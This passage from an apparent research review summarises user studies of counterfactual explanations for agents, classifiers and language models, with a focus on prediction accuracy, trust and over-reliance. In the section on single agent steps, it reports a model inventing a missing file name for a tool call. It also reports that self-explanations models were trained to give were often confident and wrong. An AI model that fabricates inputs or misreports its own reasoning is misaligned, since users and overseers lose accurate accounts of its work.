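In principle, semifactuals can help people predict an agent's actions. In the kitchen example, which has 256 possible policies, a pair in which the action stayed the same ruled out as many policies as a pair in which it changed. But the dragon game has six actions, so learning that the agent still wouldn't shoot leaves five possibilities. The best semifactual group scored about the same as the RACCER group, perhaps because knowledge of the game accounted for most of both groups' scores, although the two studies had different participants.

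### Naming the danger on the other path

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) included people who received no explanation. Participants saw a simple map and predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some of the colored shapes on the map were dangerous to the agent, but participants didn't know which. In the first of three rounds, the researchers made sure everyone was wrong by deciding which shapes were dangerous only after the participant had answered.

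Everyone then saw the agent's real choice, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The experiential explanation compared the agent's path with the one the participant had expected. One such explanation might be that going down would take the agent near dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer.

To produce these sentences, the researchers trained an extra network for each source of reward alongside the agent. The network for source *c* learns

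*U*(*s*, *a*) = |*r*| + γ max *U*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *r* is the reward from that source after action *a* in situation *s*, *s′* is the next situation, the maximum is over the next actions *a′*, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Taking the absolute value means that a penalty counts as a strong influence, just as a prize does. The program simulates both paths, averages each influence along them and puts the main differences into words.

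The second and third rounds tested what people had learned. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Explanation | Participants | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Average expected reward for each path | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| Heatmap of expected reward | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Agent's real choice only | 20 | 11 (55%) |

Random guessing would get both answers right 25 percent of the time. The experiential group did significantly better than the people who saw only the agent's choice, but its lead over the groups given the other two explanations wasn't significant. The task was also fairly easy, because the explanation named the dangerous shape and participants only had to remember it.

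After each round, participants wrote down why they had made their choice, and the researchers sorted these reasons. In the experiential group, 71 percent used the kind of information contained in the explanation they were given, compared with 21 percent (about four of 19) in the heatmap group. Twelve of those 19 got both predictions right, so at least eight did so without using what the heatmap showed. Many relied on what the agent had done before. Scoring only the predictions would therefore have overstated how much the heatmap helped.

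The sentences also come from the extra networks rather than the policy itself, so a sentence can mention an influence that didn't decide the action. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined these networks to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were right 72 percent of the time, or 83 percent in situations where at least one influence was strong.

### Counterfactuals or more footage?

The coffee-making experiment by Singh and colleagues gives the clearest comparison with ordinary footage, because both groups saw the same videos and snapshots. The group that also saw generated images was right more than twice as often as the other group and took no longer, at about three and a half minutes per failure.

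Two networks generated the images. One is a world model, which predicts what the agent will see after an action, and the other predicts what the agent saw before the action. Given the action that a user wanted, the first network predicts the result, and the second works back from that result to a situation in which the agent should have preferred that action. Singh and colleagues hope that people could use such images to control an agent they can't retrain by rearranging its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

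People clearly did better than a group without explanations only when the material brought them close to the answer. The coffee images showed the layout the agent expected, the experiential sentences named the dangerous shape, and the bars shown with COViz gave the rewards that participants had to rank. With COViz alone, people had to work out why the car had preferred one path to the other, and the evidence of a gain is weak.

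None of these experiments gave the control group extra footage to make up for the missing counterfactuals. A COViz video shows two paths where the plain clip shows one, so some of any gain could come just from watching more driving. Extra footage can help: in the Ms. Pac-Man study, the video of similar moments contained only extra footage and did far better than the other three explanations. The poor results with real screens in the Space Invaders experiment suggest otherwise, but those screens were still images. No study described here has compared counterfactual examples with an equal amount of well-chosen footage.

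How researchers choose the examples would affect the result. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) had a robot teach people its policy through demonstrations. They selected demonstrations that differed strongly from what a learner would expect, given what the learner already understood. These learners were better at predicting the robot's behavior in difficult cases but worse in easy ones, so testing them only on easy cases would have made this selection method look harmful.

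## Experiments with classifiers and language models

Studies of systems that make one decision at a time have larger samples. A loan model, for example, decides based on a few facts about an applicant, so researchers can show each participant dozens of cases in half an hour and recruit a hundred or more people online. Most of these experiments have two stages. Participants first study cases along with the system's decisions and explanations, then predict its decisions on new cases without explanations. The second stage tests simulatability, and guessing is right half the time if there are two possible decisions.

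### Yes/no features and numerical ones

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used this design with 127 people and an imaginary app called SafeLimit. The app predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on five features: units drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether their stomach was full.

In each of 40 cases, people guessed the app's decision and then saw the right answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group saw a "because" statement (John was over the limit because he drank four units), and a control group saw only the decision. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

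Over both stages, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 percent of the time, the "because" group 61.4 percent and the control group 59.0 percent. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, by about four answers in 80, but not than the "because" group. People were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals than with the "because" statements, and trusted the app more after seeing them.

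The advantage was no larger in the second stage than in the first. Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals helped people reason in both stages but didn't help them learn more between the two. But people made each guess before seeing its explanation, so even in the first stage only the explanations of earlier cases could have helped them. Either they did all their learning within the first few cases, or the groups differed slightly from the start.

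Between the two stages, people improved on the two features with only two possible values, gender and a full or empty stomach, but not on the three numerical features. The improvement didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so Warren and colleagues attribute it to practice rather than the explanations. They add that the number of different values may matter more than the type of feature, since the cases included 60 different drinking times and 36 different weights. Either way, a robot's owner might learn more easily from a counterfactual that replaces glass with ceramic than from one that moves an object three centimeters further left.

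The experiment didn't test whether people could work out for themselves which feature mattered, as an owner would have to. Each question in the second stage told them which feature to consider, such as the person's weight. SafeLimit also used a standard formula for blood alcohol, so the features that affected the app's output also affect blood alcohol in reality. Someone who ignored the app and relied on what they knew about drinking could still have done well.

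### When people already know the subject

Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin separated knowledge of the app from knowledge of drinking in four experiments, each with 173 to 186 people. Some participants worked with SafeLimit and others with ChemSafe, an imaginary app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases and logic under unfamiliar labels, so that units of alcohol became pH, for example, and the state of a person's stomach became a technical rating. People studied 16 cases with explanations and then judged 16 new ones.

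In two of the experiments, the app always made the opposite of the correct decision and gave a backwards explanation, for example that drinking less would have put someone over the limit. Two of the experiments also asked people for their own decision, such as whether they would be prepared to drive, instead of asking them to predict the app's decision. The table shows how often their answers matched the app's decisions.

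| The app's decisions | What people gave | Matched the app, alcohol | Matched the app, chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A prediction of the app | 66% | 56% |
| Correct | Their own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Reversed | A prediction of the app | 42% | 52% |
| Reversed | Their own decision | 43% | 53% |

Familiarity helped only when the app was right. When the alcohol app was reversed, people predicted it less accurately than a coin would have. The app was perfectly consistent, so anyone who noticed that it got everything backwards could have predicted it well. Most people apparently expected it to follow the real rules about drinking, even after 16 examples to the contrary. This is the opposite of the mistake in the salary-predictor study, where people took a fact about the model for a fact about the world. (The 43 percent in the last row is not a mistake of this kind. People who won't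 drive drunk just because an app approves are being sensible.)

A rough calculation shows how little people learned from the app itself. Let *K* be the number of percentage points that prior beliefs add to accuracy when the app is right, and take away when it is reversed. Let *L* be what people gain from studying the app, and assume that they gain equally from both versions. For alcohol,

50 + *L* + *K* = 66 and 50 + *L* − *K* = 42

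which gives *K* = 12 and *L* = 4. The same calculation for chemicals gives *K* = 2 and *L* = 4. On these assumptions, 16 explained cases added about four points in either subject, and what people already believed about alcohol counted for three times as much.

People were also more confident in their predictions about alcohol than about chemicals, even with the reversed app, where their predictions about alcohol were less accurate. The researchers suggest that this confidence came from people's knowledge of drinking rather than their understanding of the app. Similarly, a home robot's owner knows a lot about mugs, and may keep predicting common-sense behavior even if the robot's policy departs from it.

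These experiments also compared counterfactuals with "because" statements. When people had to predict the app's decisions and the app was right, they rated counterfactuals as more helpful, but their predictions were equally accurate with either type of explanation. When people made their own decisions, those who had seen counterfactuals agreed with the app's decisions slightly more often. In this task, counterfactuals helped more when the correct decision was favorable, and "because" statements helped more when it was unfavorable. In both situations, the more helpful explanation was the one that mentioned the unfavorable outcome. The experiments had no group that saw decisions without explanations, so they can't show whether either type was better than none.

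### Learning by feeding aliens

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used an imaginary subject, so participants had no prior beliefs about it. They fed a pack of aliens, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. The game had 12 rounds, and after every two rounds players saw a summary of their last two diets. Half of the players also saw counterfactuals, which were similar diets that would have produced a better result. Players learned from the results of their own choices rather than from cases somebody else had picked.

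In the first experiment, with 39 people, the amount of plant 2 affected growth only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. About one in eight of the 16,807 possible diets met both conditions. By the last round, nobody in the group without counterfactuals had a pack larger than the minimum of two aliens, while the packs of those who saw counterfactuals grew. In the second experiment, with 43 people, growth depended only on plants 2 and 4, so two in seven diets met the remaining condition. Some people now learned without counterfactuals, but those who saw them still did much better.

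Afterwards, players said which plants had been relevant. They scored a point for each of the five plants that they classified correctly.

| | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals | Score for naming no plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three relevant plants | 1.9 of 5 | 3.0 of 5 | 2 |
| Two relevant plants | 3.0 of 5 | 3.2 of 5 | 3 |

The difference was significant only in the first experiment. Kuhl and colleagues warn that the score may miss real differences in the second, where everyone who saw counterfactuals named plant 2, compared with 57 percent of the others.

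But the same figures imply that people who saw counterfactuals did poorly on the other four plants. Without the point they all earned for plant 2, they averaged 2.2 out of 4, and random guessing would average 2. Anyone who named plant 2 alone would have got 3 of those 4, missing only plant 4, so many players must have named plants that did nothing. They had found the main cause but couldn't reliably tell plant 4, which made it work, from the irrelevant plants. In the kitchen example, an owner making the same mistake would correctly say that the robot avoids glass, but would miss that it does so only when the cat is there and would also blame the color of the table.

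People can also play well without this knowledge. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) compared two ways of choosing which better diet to show players in the same game. One group saw the diet closest to their own that would have worked, and the other saw only diets from the model's training data, which were usually further from what the player had chosen. In data from 74 people, the closest diets led to larger packs in the last two rounds, although the researchers had expected the second group to do better.

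However, the players who saw the closest diets scored 2.85 out of 5 for naming relevant plants, which was not significantly better than the 2.5 expected from random answers. The other group scored 3.21, which was significantly better than random. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly, so this isn't evidence that the closest diets made people worse at naming relevant plants. But a growing pack is weak evidence of understanding, because a player can copy the counterfactual diet without working out which plants matter.

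The direction of the counterfactual matters as well. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) showed 161 people diets that would have done better, diets that would have done worse, one of each, or neither. People shown only better diets played best, and they knew more about the relevant plants than people shown only worse ones. This seems to conflict with the Dublin experiments, where mentioning a bad outcome helped. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that an explanation works best when it fits the task, and trying to make a pack grow is a different task from avoiding driving home drunk. A technician might need one pair of examples to help an owner understand why a robot drops mugs and another to help the owner prevent it.

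### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual with a single value gives little information about nearby values. A loan applicant who learns that an income of $854 would have been enough still doesn't know whether $800 would have been. Some methods therefore give a range for each feature. In terms of the earlier counting argument, a range describes the system's behavior in many situations.

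*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that gave ranges of values with explanations that gave single values. The study had 252 participants and used a loan model with four features. The model would always approve an application whose values all fell within the ranges. Participants answered 12 questions, such as which of three changes would most likely get an application approved, and whether the model would accept a new application. Those who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values.

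That is a very large difference, but the explanation for each case stayed on the screen while people answered. People shown ranges could therefore answer many questions by checking whether a number fell inside a range, and participants described doing this. People shown single values often assumed that an application close to the example would be approved, which isn't always true. The experiment shows that people read ranges more accurately, but it doesn't show what they remembered about the model once the ranges were gone. It also had no group without explanations.

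*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 236 people, using a model that predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. One group saw no explanations. The others saw scores for how much each feature contributed, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the model to predict a price 50,000 lower.

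For the first 20 houses, participants saw the features, the AI's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price. People who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those without explanations. The other two groups did not, although the difference for single values was close to significant (*p* = 0.079). The three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly, so the paper's claim that ranges are superior to single values goes beyond its results.

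For the next 20 houses, people saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw the answers and the explanation. No group did significantly better than any other on either estimate, so the benefit of ranges disappeared once people had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction.

People may have made better estimates in the first part because they understood the model, as Röber and colleagues conclude, or because they stayed closer to the AI's prediction, which was on the screen and reasonably accurate. The last part of the experiment fits the second explanation. For 30 more houses, people chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or estimate it themselves, and a smaller total error gave them a better chance of winning a gift card. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. The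 other two groups did not.

Relying on the AI was mostly a good idea here, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, all the groups chose the AI more than half the time and the differences between them disappeared. The model's accuracy never varied, so the experiment can't show whether people who saw ranges would have stopped relying on it if it had been inaccurate. It does show that an explanation can change how much people use a system without making them better at predicting it.

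### Predicting what a language model will say

Almost anything in a language model's prompt could affect its answer, including words the user gave no thought to. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the numbers 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses.

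The altered prompt was the same except that the two parameters were named *a* and *b*. Gemma now made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. It had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

Someone given the explanation "the parameter names cause the error" could have predicted this result without running the second prompt. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation lets people make such predictions. Yanda Chen and others proposed the measure in 2023 for yes/no questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a model whose output is that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about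 the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

In the mug example, the altered situation was the explanation, and the owner had to infer a cause from it. In these studies, the model explains itself in words, and people are tested on an altered prompt. The results therefore measure how well people apply a stated reason to a new case, and are weaker evidence of whether they can find the reason by comparing two cases.

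Limpijankit and colleagues extend the measure to longer outputs using two quantities:

precision = average of 1[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *h*(*x′*)]

generality = 1 − average similarity of *x′* and *x″*

Here *x′* and *x″* are altered prompts to which the explanation applies, *M*(*x′*) is what the model writes, and *h*(*x′*) is the set of outputs that a reader of the explanation would expect. An explanation that covers only near-copies of the original prompt may be precise but has little generality.

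Because a reader can't list every summary a model might write, Limpijankit and colleagues split each explanation into small pieces, such as "the summary should include the key event". Human annotators then checked whether each piece appeared in the altered prompt and in the new output. For news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, 81 to 89 percent of the expected pieces appeared, depending on when the model wrote the explanation. For medical suggestions, 51 to 59 percent did, and the explanations applied to a narrower range of prompts.

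People did the checking in this study but made no predictions. The scores apply to a reader who believes every explanation and takes it literally. Real readers may discount a dubious explanation or misunderstand a good one.

### People compared with models that stand in for them

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people make the predictions. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, the answer that GPT-4 gave, and an altered version of the question. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. (GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind the models of 2026.)

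People became much more confident after seeing the explanations, but they got hardly any more answers right. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or by about 15 answers in 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Since the explanations always came second, some of the extra confidence may come from a second look at the questions.

The type of alteration affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. When the researchers changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some", people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer 82 percent of the time without an explanation. When the altered question reversed an assumption in the original, they were right only 36 percent of the time without an explanation and 40 percent with one. Accuracy that far below 50 percent suggests that people shared a habit. They may have expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer, a shortcut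 many of them used when the two questions were similar.

The volunteers' written reasons show that people did best when the altered question mentioned a criterion given in the explanation. A plausible detail that had no bearing on the next answer could also mislead them. One volunteer noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

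Hong and Roth also ran the test with two language models as judges instead of people. The explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with two points for people. On the questions people answered, the model judge agreed with them about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement.

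The comparison isn't exact, because the models judged explanations from three systems, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The models could also decline to guess, which the volunteers could not, so part of the models' gain may come from declining less often once they had an explanation. But a researcher who had tested only the models would have concluded that the explanations were very useful, and the volunteers' results give little support for that.

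| Study | Who judged | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limpijankit and colleagues | People | Checked outputs against explanations | 81–89% of expected pieces present in summaries, 51–59% in medical suggestions |
| Hong and Roth | 28 people | Predicted GPT-4's answers | Explanations added 2 points |
| Hong and Roth | Two language models | Predicted three models' answers | Explanations added about 31 and 15 points |
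| Karvonen and colleagues | Language models | Predicted whether an edit would change a response | Tools for reading a model's internal activity added nothing |

The August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues uses language models as judges. Their program collects responses to real users' prompts and has a language model pick out unexpected behavior. The same kind of model then runs five to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and samples new responses. Each investigation costs roughly one to two dollars. One investigation found that a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

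The researchers used these experiments to make claims of the form "this edit would change this behavior". They counted a claim as true if the edit shifted the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity didn't improve its estimates. Their descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Saliency maps also don't show viewers whether a feature caused the behavior.

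Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behavior. On new cases, these explanations helped weaker models predict the behavior but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong. This result and the difference between Hong and Roth's two judges show that an explanation's value depends heavily on the reader, so researchers can't assume that any single model reads explanations as a lay user does.

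The experiments themselves may be the more useful product of this work for studies with people. They supply thousands of cases in which researchers know which edit changed a model's behavior, without having to build a flaw into the model first. Researchers could show lay users the two prompts and their responses and ask which difference mattered. Seeing only one response to each prompt would sometimes mislead them, though. With the renamed parameters, the error would appear and then disappear in about 84 percent of such pairs, and most effects are weaker.

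### From one answer to a long run

Some of these findings should carry over to agents that act over many steps. People tend to predict what makes sense in the world instead of what the system does, and this tendency comes from the person, so it doesn't depend on the number of steps. It may be stronger with agents, because people readily see them as pursuing sensible goals, such as survival in the Ms. Pac-Man study. The Alien Zoo result should also carry over, because a feature that matters only in combination with another is just as hard to identify when an agent is working in a kitchen.

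The same experiments can also be done on single steps of an agent's run. One model that Karvonen and colleagues investigated had to call a software tool but lacked a file name, so it made one up. The prompt had told it to reply with no text besides the tool call. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. The edit and its effect fit on one page, and a lay user could judge the pair much as they would judge a loan decision.

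The accuracy figures for classifiers don't show how well people would predict an agent's whole run. An agent's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier's decision on one applicant doesn't change the next applicant. If an edit makes a robot turn left instead of right at the start, everything it sees afterwards is different, and a viewer can no longer tell which later differences the edited feature caused directly. Prediction errors also add up over a run, so someone who predicts each action correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 35 percent chance of predicting ten in a row.

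The participants also had less to work out than a robot's owner would. SafeLimit's users saw five labeled features in a table, and the house buyers saw ten. A robot's owner sees a moving scene and first has to decide what counts as a feature. An agent may also respond to something no longer visible, such as an instruction it received 50 steps earlier, which a table of current features would not include.

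The Alien Zoo players could choose what to try next, an advantage that an owner could also be given. An owner who suspects the cat could ask the technician for a run without it, then one with the cat back and a ceramic mug. This would let the owner test a combination without waiting for someone else to select the right pair. But the players were trying to grow a pack, and once they had a diet that worked, they had little reason to find out why. An owner who only wants the mug delivered may also stop investigating once it arrives.

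## Confidence, trust and reliance compared with accuracy

Owners usually stop asking for more recordings once they feel they understand the robot. That makes sense only if people who feel sure tend to be right. This is hard to settle from the studies, partly because they use "trust" to mean three different things.

### Three meanings of trust

| Meaning | How researchers measure it | What counts as too much |
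|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own judgment | A rating after each answer, or one at the end | More confidence than accuracy warrants |
| A stated opinion of the system | Ratings of how trustworthy, useful or satisfying it is | No agreed standard |
| Acting on the system's output (reliance) | How often people follow its advice or let it decide | Following it when it is wrong |

Confidence, trust, reliance and accuracy can differ within the same person. An owner who is certain that a robot drops glass may therefore distrust it and never let it near a wineglass. Gyevnar and Towers add that who takes part and how researchers word the questions may affect ratings more than they affect behavior.

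Reliance is the easiest of the three to check against the truth. In a two-step study, people make a decision, see the AI's suggestion and then decide again. The cases where the AI disagreed with them give three quantities:

over-trust = P(switch | first choice right, AI wrong)

warranted trust = P(switch | first choice wrong, AI right)

under-trust = 1 − warranted trust

An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive raises both warranted trust in good advice and over-trust in bad advice, whereas one that helps people tell good advice from bad widens the gap between warranted trust and over-trust.

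Other studies count how often people's answers match the AI's when the AI is wrong. That count includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. If 40 of 100 people choose a wrong answer unaided and 60 choose it when the AI suggests it, the measure is 60 percent, although the advice raised the share of wrong answers by only 20 percentage points.

### More confident, but no better at preventing crashes

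The user study in *ACTER* is the best-known case of confidence rising when accuracy did not. It had 60 participants from six English-speaking countries, in two groups. Everyone studied ten crashes by a simulated car that could change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on at each step. For each crash, a program had searched for a sequence of actions similar to the car's last five that would have avoided the crash.

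Both groups saw which action to change, but only one saw what the car should have done instead.

Participants then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which earlier action to change, and how, to prevent each crash. Each crash had only one solution. A display error spoiled one of the ten questions, leaving nine.

| | Saw counterfactual sequences | Saw only the responsible action |
|---|---|---|
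| Identified the action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.0% | 18.5% |

With 30 people in each group, these percentages are 115 and 114 right answers out of 270 for identifying the action, and 46 and 50 for correcting the failure. People who had studied ten worked corrections were no better at correcting a new crash than people who had seen none.

The counterfactual group nevertheless reported more confidence in their understanding of the car (*p* = 0.034). They also rated their explanations as more useful (*p* = 0.035), detailed (*p* = 0.009) and actionable (*p* = 0.047). The differences in satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trustworthiness were not significant, though satisfaction was close.

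None of the eight one-sided tests on the confidence ratings would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings when there are many tests. The correction would require each *p*-value to be below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. All eight ratings favored the counterfactuals, but they came from the same 60 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

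If the difference in confidence is real, at least one group must have been miscalibrated, since the two were equally accurate. But we can't tell from one overall rating whether the counterfactual group was too sure or the other group not sure enough. The study also had no group without explanations, so we don't know whether either kind helped. If participants chose among the car's last five actions, guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time, and both groups did much better than that.

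The researchers suspect that the task was too complex for counterfactuals alone, because people had to connect a chain of actions to an outcome instead of studying one situation at a time.

### When an explanation changes someone's mind

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used the two-step design. Participants looked at the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

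The analysis covered 283 people. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw colored highlights, a bar chart or text showing how much each fact about the student had counted. The study shows how an explanation can affect reliance, although none of its explanations was counterfactual.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong. The table splits these figures by whether people said they had experience with AI.

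| Explanation | Experience with AI | Switched when the AI was wrong (over-trust) | Switched when the AI was right (warranted trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | No | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| All conditions | Yes | 32.3% | 47.1% |
| Text | No | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Text | Yes | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| Bar chart | Yes | 59.0% | 53.0% |

The text was very persuasive to people without AI experience, but almost equally so whether the AI was right or wrong. Among experienced people, the gap between the two cases was 14 points, about the same as the average for all participants. Experienced people who saw the bar chart switched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Spillner and colleagues didn't test these subgroup differences separately for over-trust and warranted trust, and some may be due to chance. They did find that AI experience significantly weakened the text's overall persuasive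 effect.

People's accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3 percent afterwards. Always accepting the suggestion would have given 73 percent, so people using their own judgment alongside the AI did no better than the AI alone.

### Feeling competent and becoming competent

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations improve people's own decision-making skill. The 628 participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people, such as a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with an AI's help, then five more alone. One group did all the tasks without AI help.

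Some participants saw only reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw a contrastive explanation, which compared the AI's choice with the one that a model of laypeople's answers predicted the participant would make. For example, the AI recommended pilates for Natalie and explained why it was better for flexibility than resistance training, which many people would choose. The results apply only indirectly to contrastive pairs, which compare two situations rather than two answers to the same question.

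After adjustment for initial skill, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47 percent of the final tasks right, compared with 39 percent for those who had seen only the AI's reasons and 32 percent for those who had worked without AI. But contrastive explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people in both explanation groups gave its answer 58 percent of the time.

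Some of them would have given that answer anyway, because the researchers had the AI make the mistake that laypeople were most likely to make. Accuracy on these questions, which was 29 percent without AI and 14 percent with it, is a better measure of the harm. The contrastive explanations could hardly have helped, since the alternative they discussed was even worse than the AI's suggestion.

People's sense of competence was almost uncorrelated with how much they had learned (correlation 0.01). Those who saw only the AI's reasons felt about as competent as those who saw contrastive explanations, despite learning less. Another group, who had to answer before seeing a contrastive explanation of their own choice, felt less competent but did not learn significantly less.

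Participants also rated how connected they felt to the AI and how much they trusted it. This rating correlated with accuracy during the AI-assisted tasks (0.26) and with over-reliance (0.22). People who trust an AI may simply follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong, which would explain both correlations.

### When counterfactuals made people more skeptical

The main evidence that counterfactuals can reduce over-trust comes from Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023). Seven therapists and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth. They assessed each movement on their own, then again after seeing an AI's assessment.

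Everyone used two versions of the system, with eight videos in each. One version showed a chart of the three measurements that had most influenced the AI. The other also gave written counterfactuals, which described how measurements such as the range of elbow movement would have to change for the AI to give a different score. In each version, the AI was right about three videos and wrong about five.

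Lee and Chew report the effect as a share of all decisions, but over-trust concerns only the decisions where the AI was wrong, which the counts separate from the rest.

| | Reduction in agreement when the AI was wrong | Reduction in agreement when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 28 of 50 decisions (56 points) | 4 of 30 decisions (13 points) |
| Therapists | 11 of 35 decisions (31 points) | 6 of 21 decisions (29 points) |

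Counterfactuals made the therapists about equally likely to reject good and bad advice, which looks like general skepticism. The students became much more selective.

However, another result casts doubt on the size of the students' improvement. When the AI was wrong, their F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, fell below their own unaided level by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. If counterfactuals had prevented 28 errors in 50 decisions, the difference between the two drops should be far larger than four points. The students may already have been doing better on the videos in the counterfactual version before they saw the AI's answer.

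Participants' stated trust was 73.78 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45.20 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew point out that the lower figure is closer to the AI's accuracy of 37.5 percent on these videos. But a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy, and they deliberately chose videos that the AI often got wrong. In testing, the same model scored about 93 out of 100 for judging range of motion and 79 for spotting unnecessary movements. If users were equally skeptical of a system that performed this well, they would reject a lot of correct advice.

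People also took longer to decide with the counterfactuals, at 75 seconds per decision instead of 57, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time they spent thinking.

### Why people might feel surer than they should

One proposed cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works. An owner who can say "it drops glass" may feel they understand the robot until someone asks what it will do with a clear plastic mug. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes an argument by Chromik and others that simple explanations of single decisions encourage this mistake.

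The crash study fits the idea but doesn't test it. Participants rated their confidence after attempting the new crashes, and the counterfactual group was still more confident, even though trying to apply an explanation should expose gaps in a person's understanding. However, nobody had told participants how many they had got wrong. To test the illusion directly, researchers would have people rate their understanding, explain step by step how the agent decides, and then rate their understanding again.

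People may also infer more from a neat contrast than it contains because it is so easy to read. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change had mattered most to the original score.

The smallest change that would reverse a decision doesn't always involve the factor that affected it most. Suppose an applicant is five points short of approval, having lost 40 points for missed payments and six for a low income. The smallest change that gets them approved may be a slightly higher income, although the missed payments lowered their score far more.

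The mistake was also hard to correct. One participant still believed it after reading a separate explanation that showed how much each feature had contributed. However, the interviewers asked for information that the counterfactual couldn't supply, which may have encouraged people to guess. In a later experiment with 316 people, a chatbot helped participants recognize unsupported conclusions by telling them what an explanation couldn't show and then supplying the missing information. That experiment used two other kinds of explanation, so it is unclear whether the chatbot would also help with counterfactuals.

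The evidence that ease of reading itself produces trust is mixed. In the stroke study, people trusted the chart-only version more, and one therapist preferred it because it was "faster to read and process information". But when Spillner and colleagues presented the same information in three formats, highlights took the least time and had no significant effect on whether people switched, while the text took the longest and led the most people to switch.

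People may also be persuaded by the mere presence of an explanation. In 45 percent of cases, Spillner and colleagues' participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation together. In the explanation for one question, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those who saw that question missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them on that question, so they had little reason to read further.

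In the crash study, the counterfactuals also contained more information than the explanations they were compared with. The two groups' ratings differed most clearly on how detailed the explanations were, and people may have judged their own understanding by how much information they received.

### Accuracy and confidence across the studies

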